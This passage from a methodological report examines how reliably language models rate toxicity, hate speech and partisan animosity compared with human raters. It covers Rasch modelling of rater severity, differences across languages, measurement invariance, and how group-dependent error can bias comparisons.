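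Researchers have often used toxicity scores to study hate speech, which is a different construct. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. "Families of that religion should not be allowed to buy houses here" is hate speech even though it is calm, and the remark about tomatoes is not hate speech. Classifiers trained to detect hate speech also give high scores to toxic text that isn't hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 38 percent of the tweets in the top 0.5 percent by hate score were profane or aggressive without targeting a protected group.

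Toxicity scores are also a poor measure of hostility between political parties. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of Congress in which no cut-off on Perspective's toxicity score gave an F1 above .33 against human codes for political incivility.

A team that prompts a model can at least define the construct itself. For example, users of Llama Guard, an open moderation model, supply the policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its software. They recommend using models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and publishing the prompt.

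### How often people disagree

People who work from the same definition of toxicity still disagree about which comments meet it. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used Phi-4, a fairly small open model, to label about 20 million chat messages from the game-streaming site Twitch, using the site's own categories of harmful messages. Three game researchers then labelled 100 messages, 50 toxic and 50 not, without seeing the model's labels. The average kappa was .53 between the model and the researchers, and .55 among the researchers.

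If the model's labels divide the sample in half, as seems likely, a kappa of .53 means the model and a researcher agreed on about 76 of the 100 messages. Pairs of researchers would have agreed on about as many, differing on nearly one message in four. Agreement was lower on the type of toxicity, with a kappa of .32 among researchers and .42 between researchers and the model. In almost a third of the disagreements about type, the model chose "bullying" and the researcher chose "profanity".

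Phi-4 looks much better on a public set of 5,000 labelled messages, where its F1 was 94.5 percent. F1 can't be compared directly with kappa because they are on different scales, and the public set probably contains more clear cases than a live chat.

A balanced sample of 100 messages can't show how many toxic messages the model misses. Phi-4 flagged only 2.4 percent of the whole chat. Suppose people found 2 toxic messages among the 50 it had not flagged, and the same rate held for all unflagged messages. There would then be more toxic messages among the unflagged messages than among the flagged ones, so the model would be finding fewer than half of the toxic messages.

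Moderators also disagree about what to remove, even when they have formal rules to apply. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderator actions in 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities. About 13.5 percent of the actions were part of disputed cases, in which one moderator approved a comment and another removed it. At least one of the moderators was a bot in nearly half of these cases. Two moderators reviewing the same comment would probably disagree more often than 13.5 percent of the time, because a typical comment in the logs had only one action and so couldn't be disputed. The figure covers every kind of rule-breaking, from spam to trolling, so it isn't an estimate for toxicity alone.

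Language models did worse on the disputed cases than on the others, partly because of the scoring. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action on a comment as the correct answer, so a model that matches the overruled moderator's decision is scored as wrong.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that raters' demographics and beliefs affect what they label toxic in borderline cases. Raters may also be judging different things. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) identifies eight facets of online hate speech from interviews with seven researchers who had studied or experienced it, including who is speaking, who the target is and what the speaker intends. An anonymous comment reveals little about the speaker or the intention, so raters have to fill these in from their own experience.

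Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that disagreements between models and people often come from ambiguous texts and vague rules, and that a team shouldn't assume the model is wrong. They had 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers classify texts from 14 political-science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, people agreed more with each other and with the models.

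The tasks were not about toxicity. The three students were the paper's own authors, and they drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, so the codebooks may have suited the models. A text can also be hard to rate without being ambiguous. For example, a Twitch message about a missed goal may have one obvious meaning to everybody who saw the miss, but raters who read only the chat log have to guess.

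### The Measuring Hate Speech instrument

If raters disagree for systematic reasons, a majority vote discards information about both the comment and the raters. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) presents the Measuring Hate Speech questionnaire, which keeps that information and is the closest thing this field has to a validated scale.

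The scale started from a theory of eight levels: supportive speech, counterspeech (replies that oppose hate speech), neutral mentions of a group, bias, hostility, dehumanization, violence and genocide. Ten items cover a comment's sentiment, how respectful, insulting or humiliating it is, whether it presents the group as inferior or superior, whether it dehumanizes the group, whether it calls for violence or for mass killing, whether it attacks or defends the group, and whether it is hate speech under a definition printed in the question. The last item offers "yes", "no" and "unclear", and the other nine have five options each.

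In August and September 2019, 11,143 workers in the United States used the questionnaire to rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy and colleagues sampled many comments that seemed likely to be very hateful or supportive, since most comments are neither. Each worker rated 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that large numbers of workers rated, and each of the other 20 went to four workers. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) presented the data to other researchers.

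The resulting scores had a reliability of .94. According to Kennedy and colleagues, that is enough to tell apart five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight in the theory. The scores correlated at .66 with Perspective's toxicity score but only .42 with its "identity attack" score, even though "identity attack" sounds much closer to hate speech. A classifier trained on the questionnaire data reached a correlation of .84.

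The scale is weak at its upper end, where people hardly distinguished violence from genocide (their answers about the two correlated at .93). Most items also had more options than people could use consistently. In the version Sachdeva and Boudol used to test language models in 2026, only sentiment and respect kept all five options, and five of the ten items were cut to two.

### How the Rasch model separates comments from raters

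A score from four workers depends on which four they are. Kennedy and colleagues dealt with this by using a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the comment, the item and the rater separately:

> log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks option k over the option just below it, where higher options are more hateful. On the right side:

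- **θ_n** is the hatefulness of comment n, which is what the researchers want to know.
- **δ_i** is the difficulty of item i. Genocide is a difficult item because only an extremely hateful comment will get an "agree".
- **α_j** is the severity of rater j. A severe rater is hard to convince and so finds less hate. (This α is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.)
- **τ_k** is the threshold for option k, the extra difficulty of moving up to it from the option below.

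In this example, an invented comment has θ = 1.5, an item about insults has δ = 0.5, and the threshold for moving from "neither" to "agree" is τ = 0.5. Before the rater's severity is included, the right side of the equation is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows the results for three raters: two language models, with the severities that Sachdeva and Boudol estimated, and an invented person.

| Rater | Severity | Log-odds | Odds | Chance of "agree" over "neither" |
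|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 1.77 | 5.9 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 66% |
| A severe person | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.6 | 38% |

Every row uses the same comment and question. Llama's odds are about three times those of GPT-5.4, and the equation implies the same ratio for every other comment and item because it always subtracts severity in the same way.

Researchers estimate all four quantities at once from the ratings. An "agree" from the severe person then raises the estimate of θ more than an "agree" from Llama does. This only works if raters score some of the same comments. Without that overlap, the software couldn't tell whether someone who rated 20 comments as vicious happened to receive vicious comments or is quick to see hate. The six reference comments and the shared batches connect all the raters.

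Unusually, Kennedy and colleagues conclude from this that low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in the data, since two people with very different severities ought to give different answers. Instead, each person needs to apply a consistent standard. However, the equation can't detect a bias that all the raters share.

The equation also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that equal scores mean the same thing whoever did the rating. Raters violate this assumption if they are slow to see insults but quick to see violence, or if their standard depends on which group the comment attacks. Researchers can check for this by adding a term for a particular combination of rater and item, or rater and group, and testing whether it differs from zero.

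### Nine models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the items for 70 reference comments, each rated by more than 200 people, and for about 5,990 other comments. Each comment in the larger set needed at least four human raters, at least 75 percent of whom agreed on a single target group. This rule excluded comments with an unclear target, which would probably have been harder for the models too.

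Refusals were rare. Seven of the nine models rated all 5,990 comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to rate 44 and Kimi K2.5 refused 104. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 8 of the 70 reference comments. Even a few refusals can matter if the refused comments are the most hateful ones, because leaving them out would lower the average.

The researchers first fitted the Rasch equation to the language models' answers alone, as a team without human raters would have to. The resulting order of the 5,990 comments was similar to their order on the human scale, with a rank correlation of .916. The nine models together are therefore a fair substitute for human raters when sorting comments from least to most hateful.

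The distances between items were less similar across the two scales. Respect, attack and insult were spaced about the same on both, but dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. A Rasch scale also spreads out when raters are more consistent, and the models agreed with one another more than people did on most items. This greater agreement could explain part of the wider spacing, though it should have widened the lower end of the scale as well.

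Next, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments and items at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only each language model's severity and the thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they rated comments as hateful more readily. Severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at −0.26 and Claude Opus 4.6 at −0.49. A platform that set its cut-off using human ratings would remove more comments than it intended with any of these models. If the difference were the same for every item and group, the platform could correct it by moving the cut-off.

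More capable models tended to be more severe. Across 33 models, severity correlated at .52 with a general capability index (p = .0015), so capability accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in severity. These models provide weaker evidence than 33 independent ones would, because 25 of them come from just four companies and may share training methods. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest several explanations, including changes in training over time, more use of reasoning, and better judgement of nuance. Among the nine main models, the more severe ones are closer to the median person, but the correlation gives no reason to expect the trend to stop there. A still more severe model could start to miss comments that most people consider hateful.

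### Items on which models and people differ

A single overall number would hide a pattern in the agreement figures for the 70 reference comments. The last column compares each model with the median human answer and averages the nine results.

| Item | Options people could use | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Weighted kappa, models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | .779 | .860 | .896 |
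| Respect | 5 | .810 | .874 | .920 |
| Insult | 4 | .724 | .842 | .874 |
| Humiliation | 3 | .635 | .820 | .764 |
| Status | 2 | .542 | .734 | .815 |
| Dehumanization | 2 | .553 | .723 | .728 |
| Violence | 2 | .697 | .758 | .872 |
| Genocide | 2 | .640 | .547 | .791 |
| Attack or defend | 4 | .710 | .759 | .818 |
| Hate speech | 2 | .662 | .861 | .700 |

The models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on every item except genocide. On the hate speech item, the models' alpha of .861 was the second highest of the ten items, but their kappa with people was the lowest. The models share a standard for hate speech that differs from the human one, so running more of them would have made the result look more certain without bringing it closer to the human ratings.

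The extra terms in the Rasch equation show that all nine models were more likely to answer "yes" to the hate speech item than their general severity would predict. After reading the comments with the largest gaps, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that the models tend to answer "yes" when negative language appears near the name of a group, and they suspect safety training is the cause. Perspective once had a cruder version of this problem, when it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

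This is a problem for anyone who wants a short prompt, because most people limited to one question would ask "Is this hate speech?" These results suggest that a team would do better to ask whether the comment is disrespectful and whether it is insulting, since models and people agreed well on those questions, and then combine the answers itself.

On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models mostly differed from people in the opposite direction, using these labels less often. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65 percent of people said it was dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models (22 percent) did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of both people and models called it violent, but 75 percent of people also called it genocidal, compared with just one model.

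Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret these items more literally, and that reading is hard to fault. The genocide item asks whether the comment calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people, and the dehumanization item gives comparison to an animal as its example. People who were disgusted by a comment may simply have agreed with every bad thing the questionnaire said about it, much as schoolchildren who liked a classmate rated them both courteous and honest. The correlation of .93 between violence and genocide fits that explanation. If it is right, the models' wider spacing of the severe items improves on the human scale. But it is equally possible that people understood threats in context that the models missed. Agreement with the human raters can't show which explanation is right, because the accuracy of the human ratings is in question.

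The thresholds τ show how the response options for these three items can be disordered even when models agree well, as they did on violence. Suppose an item has only "disagree", "neither" and "agree", with a threshold of 1 for reaching "neither" and −1 for going on to "agree". When the rest of the equation adds up to 0, a rater picks "disagree" 42 percent of the time, "neither" 16 percent and "agree" 42 percent. For a slightly more hateful comment, "agree" is the most likely answer, and "neither" is never the most likely. Raters who use only "disagree" and "agree" can still match each other very well on which of the two they give a comment.

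Out-of-order ratings on these items don't necessarily mean that the models were confused, since people couldn't use all five options either. There may be few natural steps between a comment that calls for mass killing and one that doesn't, in which case the problem is the questionnaire. On the items about humiliation and about attacking or defending, the models used all five options in order, although people had needed fewer.

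### Question order and the targeted group

Reversing the order of the questions raised the severity of the four least capable models enough to matter, meaning that they tended to choose less hateful options. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options fell by about a quarter for MiniMax M2.5 and by almost half for GPT-OSS 120B. A team that reversed the order halfway through a project with one of these models could mistake the effect for a drop in hate speech.

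The targeted group made a difference for all kinds of models. Sachdeva and Boudol tested every combination of nine models and 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 combinations differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be significant, but some of the patterns were consistent:

- All nine models had a lower threshold for finding hate in comments about Muslims, and most had a lower one for comments about Jewish people.
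- For comments about gay people, thresholds were generally higher, so the models found less hate than expected.
- For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to which group a comment was about. Moving a single cut-off can't correct differences like these, because a change that brings a model's judgements into line with people's on comments about Muslims would move them further from people's on comments about gay people.

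These differences are also relative to the ratings of American crowd workers in 2019. If those workers tended to overlook hostility towards Muslims, a model that judged every group by the same standard would appear to have a low threshold for comments about Muslims. Earlier work on the same questionnaire found that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they belong to, so the human scale depends partly on who did the rating.

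## How well the ratings hold up across languages

The hate speech scale is based on American crowd workers' ratings of English comments, and the partisan animosity ratings are also of English posts. A model can just as easily rate posts in Hausa or Turkish, so a team can run one prompt on several languages and compare the average scores. That comparison is valid only if the model agrees with human raters in each language and a score of 3 means the same thing in all of them, but most studies test only the agreement with human raters.

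### Twelve languages in 2024

*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on 47,925 tweets, news headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages, drawn from 15 or 16 datasets (the paper gives both numbers). People had already labelled the texts for sentiment, emotions, offensiveness or moral foundations (values such as care, loyalty and purity that one theory treats as the basis of moral judgement). The prompts were short questions in English, and for other languages the researchers just added the language's name, as in "Is the following Turkish post offensive?"

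The table compares the best of the three models with the best classifier that other researchers had trained for the same task.

| Language | Construct | Best GPT model, F1 | Best trained classifier, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Sentiment | .685 | .677 |
| Arabic | Sentiment | .720 or .746 | .610 |
| English | Emotions | .782 | .785 |
| Indonesian | Emotions | .785 | .795 |
| English | Offensiveness | .746 | .829 |
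| Turkish | Offensiveness | .762 | .826 |
| Hausa | Sentiment | .682 | .826 |
| Yoruba | Sentiment | .681 | .800 |
| Kinyarwanda | Sentiment | .661 | .726 |
| Amharic | Sentiment | .646 | .640 |
| Igbo | Sentiment | .622 | .830 |
| Swahili | Sentiment | .560 | .657 |
| Twi | Sentiment | .505 | .675 |
| Tsonga | Sentiment | .448 | .607 |

The Arabic row has two figures because the paper's text and table disagree. With either figure, the models did at least as well in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish as on the same construct in English. Small differences mean little, because the tweets, the raters and sometimes the categories differed between languages (for example, the emotion categories included optimism in English, but fear and love in Indonesian). Still, the results show no sign of a large gap for these three languages, even with models that are now old.

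The GPT models did worse in the eight African languages. The best GPT model for each language averaged .60, against .72 for the trained classifiers, and beat them only in Amharic. Newer versions did much better than older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled only 29 percent of the Tsonga tweets correctly, which is worse than guessing among three categories, and its F1 in Amharic was .226, compared with .609 for GPT-4. The number of speakers predicted the results poorly, since the models did better in Kinyarwanda, which has 15 million speakers, than in Swahili, which has 220 million.

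Rathje and colleagues conclude that GPT is effective even in lesser-spoken languages, but an F1 of .448 is weak support for that. The study covers 12 languages and four constructs, but it tested more than one construct only in English. Nine of the other eleven languages have results only for sentiment. The study tested moral foundations, the hardest construct, only in English, where GPT-4's F1 was .534 for care but .192 for purity. Partisan animosity probably has more in common with moral foundations than with sentiment, so good sentiment ratings in Yoruba are weak evidence of how well a model would detect partisan animosity in that language.

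The comparison with dictionaries was also only in English. Eight people rated 213 news headlines for sentiment and four emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. The models' ratings correlated with theirs at .63 to .69 on average, while scores from two popular word-count dictionaries correlated at .28. The models' advantage is large, but Rathje and colleagues note that the makers of one dictionary had validated it against people's behaviour and self-reports rather than other people's labels.

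A model may do well on a public dataset because its training data included the labels. Rathje and colleagues addressed this by comparing when the datasets became public with when the models' training data ended. The headlines were available only on request, and the African tweets and Reddit comments were not public in 2021, when the earlier models' training data ended. But GPT-4 Turbo's training data run to December 2023, and the African tweets came out earlier that year. Memorized labels could therefore explain some of the rise in average F1 on those tweets from .520 with GPT-4 to .600 with GPT-4 Turbo, but not the earlier rise from .455 to .520.

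### Hate speech in African languages and Arabic

Recognising an insult can take local knowledge, while sentiment is often plain from a few words. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages, and native speakers labelled each as hateful, abusive or neutral. The researchers tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with and without 20 labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows results for seven of the languages, and its last column gives those of a single classifier that the researchers trained on all 15.

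| Language | GPT-4o, no examples, F1 | GPT-4o, 20 examples, F1 | Trained classifier, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | .752 | .771 | .743 |
| Algerian Arabic | .738 | .787 | .633 |
| Swahili | .737 | .846 | .912 |
| Igbo | .688 | .808 | .899 |
| Hausa | .569 | .583 | .822 |
| Twi | .527 | .759 | .787 |
| Tigrinya | .458 | .596 | .776 |
| Average of all 15 | .627 | .717 | .782 |

Even with examples, GPT-4o beat the classifier in only two of the 15 languages. One was Algerian Arabic, for which the classifier was trained on just 716 tweets. The examples helped most in some of the languages where GPT-4o scored poorly without them, but they hardly helped in Hausa. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain all of the low scores. Agreement was poor in Tigrinya (a kappa of .46) but higher in Hausa (.75). In both languages, the trained classifier did far better than GPT-4o on the same labels.

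In Hausa, the same word can be friendly or insulting depending on where the writer lives. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A model or human rater given only the tweet has to guess the region, though a human rater from Nigeria will at least know that the meaning varies.

GPT-4o is no longer a good guide to what current models can do. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results on general language tasks for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, which are newer but not the latest models. Every model still did better in English than on average across African languages. However, Gemini 2.0 identified a text's topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. The gap may therefore have closed for identifying a tweet's topic but not for judging whether it is insulting.

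Hate speech detection doesn't always work best in English. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, trained native speakers labelled random samples of one day's tweets in eight languages. About 0.3 percent of the tweets were hateful. The systems tested did particularly badly in the non-European languages, but they also did worse in English than in several other European languages. Perspective API's average precision, where 1 means that every hateful tweet is ranked above every harmless one, was .31 in French, .11 in English, .08 in Arabic and .02 in Turkish. To find most of the hateful tweets, GPT-5.1 had to flag far more harmless tweets than hateful ones. A model that does equally well in two languages on specially selected texts may still be impractical in both on an ordinary feed.

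Models with similar overall scores can make different kinds of error. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had native speakers label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra's F1 was fairly close to that of smaller models trained on the labels, but it tended to wrongly flag religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist. The trained models erred the other way, missing implicit sexism and sexist comments that told women how to behave. Adding the raters' definition of sexism to GPT-5.6 Terra's prompt reduced its false positives but did not eliminate them.

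Four models designed for Arabic also flagged too many comments as sexist, and they did worse than the small trained models. The language models had the most trouble with Egyptian Arabic, although it has more speakers than the other two varieties. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked whether the Egyptian comments were more often sexist, more disputed or written in heavier dialect, but these differences didn't fully explain the lower scores.

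### Urdu, Hindi and mixed-language text

Many people in South Asia write Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters and switch to English mid-sentence, which researchers call code-mixing. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested models on such text in several Indian languages, and most scored below 50 percent at detecting harm. Some of the models were very small, and the instructions were also code-mixed, so misunderstanding the task may explain part of the failure. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) reaches a similar view of existing toxicity tools and recommends treating their scores on Indian code-mixed text as evidence whose value depends on the language, spelling and slang.

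In *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), five models each classified about 4,500 Urdu texts as hateful, offensive or normal, translated them into English and classified the translations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their label for 16 to 18 percent of the texts. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed theirs for 27 and 32 percent.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues were most concerned about texts that a model passed as normal in Urdu but flagged in English. These ranged from 2.4 percent of texts for GPT-4o to 9.9 percent for Qwen 2.5. The researchers call them missed harm, but this assumes the English label is right, and translation can make a mild Urdu phrase sound harsher. Most label changes were of other kinds, such as a switch between hateful and offensive, or a text that the model flagged in Urdu and passed in English. The models are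 inconsistent across the two languages, but only a comparison with Urdu speakers' labels could show which language gives the right label more often.

### Equal agreement with people doesn't make scores comparable

Suppose a team uses one prompt to score English and Spanish posts for partisan animosity from 1 to 5, and averages the scores from several runs. Bilingual raters, who apply the same standard to both languages, have scored five posts in each. All the numbers are invented.

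| Human score | Model's score, English post | Model's score, Spanish post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average: 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The model's scores correlate with the human scores at .95 in both languages, but its Spanish scores are consistently half a point higher than its English ones. A constant gap like this doesn't affect the correlation. A team that compared the two averages would report that the Spanish posts are more hostile, although the bilingual raters found them equally hostile. If the Spanish posts were 0.3 points milder, the model would still rate them 0.2 points more hostile.

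Some statistics do change when a model's scores are too high or too low overall, but the change may be small. Krippendorff's alpha for interval data is .95 for the English posts and .90 for the Spanish ones, and most readers would call both excellent. The problem is obvious only from the average difference between the model and the raters, which papers often leave out.

What the model lacks here is measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) gives the standard definition, which for a model rater comes to this:

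> P(score | true level, language) = P(score | true level)

Once we know how much animosity a post really expresses, knowing its language should tell us nothing more about the score it will get. In practice, researchers usually test this with a simpler equation for each language:

> score = a + b × true level + error

If the slope b is the same in both languages, a given increase in animosity raises the score by the same amount in each. This condition is called metric invariance, and the invented model meets it. Comparing averages across languages also requires the intercept a to be the same, which is called scalar invariance. The model does not meet this stricter condition because its a is half a point higher in Spanish.

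A project needs scalar invariance if it compares scores across languages, as when a feed mixes posts in both languages or a study claims that one country's politics is nastier than another's. The extra half point doesn't affect a feed that ranks only Spanish posts against each other. It also doesn't affect a study of whether Spanish posts become more hostile before an election, provided the model stays the same throughout.

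The true level is unknown, so a team has to use human scores instead, and these may not be comparable across languages either. If English-speaking raters score English posts and Spanish-speaking raters score Spanish ones, a half-point gap could come from the model or from one panel scoring more severely than the other. Bazaid and Zubiaga's data have this limitation because raters saw only comments in their own dialect. Comparing the panels would require more than one of them to rate some of the same comments, just as the Rasch model for hate speech relied on shared comments to link its raters.

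Bilingual raters can supply that connection. The team could also have people translate a set of posts, have other bilingual speakers check that each translation is as harsh as the original, and compare the model's scores for each pair. With separate sets of 100 posts in each language, and differences between model and human scores that have a standard deviation of one point, the team could estimate the model's shift to within about 0.3 points, which is enough to detect a shift of half a point. It should also plot the differences, because a shift that appears only among the angriest posts would change b as well as a.

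Rathje and colleagues report F1 scores and correlations, none of which tests invariance, but some of the error patterns they found are relevant to it. GPT-4 tended to call neutral tweets positive or negative in both English and Arabic. A bias that both languages share distorts a comparison between them less. In Turkish, newer versions were more likely to label a tweet "not offensive". A team that switched to a newer version partway through a project could mistake the effect of the switch for a decline in offensive Turkish tweets.

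### What to translate, and who should check it

Rathje and colleagues translated their emotion prompt into Indonesian with Google Translate and used it to rate the Indonesian tweets again with GPT-4 Turbo. The new ratings agreed almost perfectly with those from the English prompt, with a weighted kappa of .95. An English prompt is therefore a reasonable default, and it lets the team use the same wording for every language. However, the test covered only one model and one fairly simple task, and the agreement doesn't show which prompt was more accurate. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite a study of eight languages in which different languages benefited from different prompting strategies. Even with an English prompt, a codebook that lists insults will need examples from the language of the posts.

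Translating every post into English makes the model's task more uniform, and sometimes it works well. *Automated assessment of creativity in multilingual narratives* used models trained on human ratings to score stories in 11 languages, both in the original and in translation. The scores correlated with people's ratings of originality at .73 or better for the translations and .72 or better for the originals. Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite one study of three South Asian languages in which translating first gave better results than prompting in the original language, and another in which translation was ineffective for code-mixed text.

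The choice of translation system matters too. Kara-Isitt and colleagues had two systems translate the same 125 texts. The three larger models changed their labels for 12 to 15 percent of the texts with Google Translate, and for 19 to 25 percent with NLLB-200, a small open system. A translation system is in effect another, unvalidated rater. If it always translates *aboki* as "friend", posts that use the word as an insult lose that meaning before the model rates them. For words like this, the team should give the model the original text, perhaps with the translation beside it.

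A team that uses survey items in its prompt can translate them itself or look for an official adaptation, which survey researchers have translated, tested on speakers of the language and revised. Models can answer a translated item quite differently from the original. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models the same psychological questionnaires in several languages. On a subscale about God's love, the models scored higher in Arabic than in English, by an average of 20.2 percent of the maximum score. The models were answering about themselves, not rating texts, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to text ratings.

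An official adaptation is the better starting point, though it doesn't guarantee comparable scores. *GYROval* (2026) discusses an index of emancipative values used to compare countries. According to one analysis, the index lacks measurement invariance across countries and cultural zones, except in the part about pro-choice attitudes. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a condition for comparing countries. Other researchers reply that violating it distorts the conclusions. Even if Welzel is right about surveys, his argument doesn't justify ignoring a half-point shift caused by the model. As with the original scale, the ratings of posts would still need their own check.

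Only native speakers can judge whether the model's scores make sense in their language, and living in the right country isn't enough to qualify someone as a rater. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the country, and some of those raters differed markedly from the rest. They then required nationality, birthplace and current residence all to match. Muhammad and colleagues couldn't find raters for African languages on the usual crowdsourcing sites, so they trained native speakers themselves and appointed one person per language to oversee quality.

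Three native speakers may not represent everyone who speaks a language or dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga's nine raters were all between 20 and 31, with two men and one woman for each dialect, and their labels may not match what older Egyptians or Moroccans consider sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga also describe an earlier Arabic dataset whose three raters differed in gender and religious belief, and whose judgements of misogyny differed systematically. Each added language also requires more human judgements. If a basic check of the eight AAPA variables takes 2,400 judgements, five languages take 12,000. A team with a smaller budget could check fewer variables, but it should still check them in every language. If the native raters' labels reveal a consistent shift in the model's ratings, the team can also use those labels to correct it.

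### Partisan animosity outside the United States

All of this assumes there is one construct to measure. On the feeling thermometer, respondents rate "the other party", which works in a country with two large ones. Dutch governments are always coalitions, and a Dutch voter may like two parties, tolerate four and detest one. Political scientists who study such countries generally ask about each party separately and combine the answers. A rating prompt would similarly have to name the parties and tell the model to record which one the post attacks.

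Some of the eight AAPA variables transfer badly to other countries. Opposition to bipartisanship counts as antidemocratic in the American set because it means refusing to work with the other half of the legislature. In Germany, the other main parties have long refused to form coalitions with the AfD, a far-right party, and defend this as protecting democracy. A German post in favour of that refusal would probably score high on the translated variable. Improving the model or the translation would not settle whether it should, because that depends on how the variable is defined.

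A construct defined for American politics can differ in another country, even one that also has two large parties. In one of the Twi tweets that Muhammad and colleagues print, the writer reports someone as saying that Ewe people who belong to the NDC are all animals. The Ewe are an ethnic group, and the NDC is one of Ghana's two main parties. The dataset gives the target as politics. Under the American codebook, the tweet would also count as name-calling against a party, but the rating would not record that the insult is about ethnicity too.

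What counts as hate speech also varies. Muhammad and colleagues count politics among the possible targets of hate, alongside ethnicity, religion, gender and disability. About three quarters of the hateful tweets in their Tigrinya data are labeled as political, whereas in Swahili most of the targets are ethnic. The researchers collected tweets using chosen keywords and accounts, so these shares don't describe Twitter as a whole. A high score on "hate" in Tigrinya therefore mostly shows that a model can find political hostility, which Americans usually treat as a separate construct.

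Before adapting the American prompts, a team could ask native speakers to collect posts that they consider hostile to a party and explain why. If their reasons match the codebook, the codebook needs only local examples. If they keep mentioning ethnicity, religion or region, the team has to decide whether to exclude those or define a new construct. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* suggests checking whether relationships that theory predicts also hold within subgroups. The team could test in each country whether posts from party accounts become more hostile as an election approaches. If they do in the United States but not in Ghana, the Ghanaian scores may be measuring something else, or Ghanaian parties may campaign differently. Someone who follows Ghanaian politics will have to judge which explanation is right.

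## Finding and correcting bias in the model's ratings

If a model rates Spanish posts half a point higher than equally hostile English ones, its error depends on the group a post belongs to. Within one language, the error can also differ between parties, dialects or years. This kind of error is more dangerous for research than most because it can make groups that are the same appear different.

### Three kinds of error

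**Random error** is unrelated to the groups a study compares. For example, the model rates a post 2 on one run and 3 on the next, or misses hostile posts at the same rate for every party. **Uniform severity** means the model's threshold is too high or too low by the same amount for all posts. **Group-dependent error** varies with who wrote the post or whom it is about, as when the thresholds for hate speech differed between comments about Muslims and comments about gay people.

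For yes-or-no ratings, one equation shows what each kind does:

> measured rate = false alarms + (sensitivity − false alarms) × true rate

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of posts with animosity that the model flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of other posts that it flags. Suppose these are 90 and 5 percent for both parties. If 20 percent of one party's posts and 30 percent of the other's contain animosity, the model will flag 22 and 30.5 percent, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. If the true rates are equal, the measured rates will differ only by chance. Random error and uniform severity can therefore hide a difference between the parties, but they don't systematically create one.

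Now suppose animosity is present in 20 percent of posts from each party, and the model is better at recognising it in one of them:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with animosity | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Correctly flagged, as a share of all posts | 18% | 14% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all posts | 4% | 4% |
| Measured rate | 22% | 18% |

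A researcher who did not correct the measured rates would report that Party A is more hostile. With 1,000 posts per party, the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ .025). Collecting more posts would only make the wrong result look more certain.

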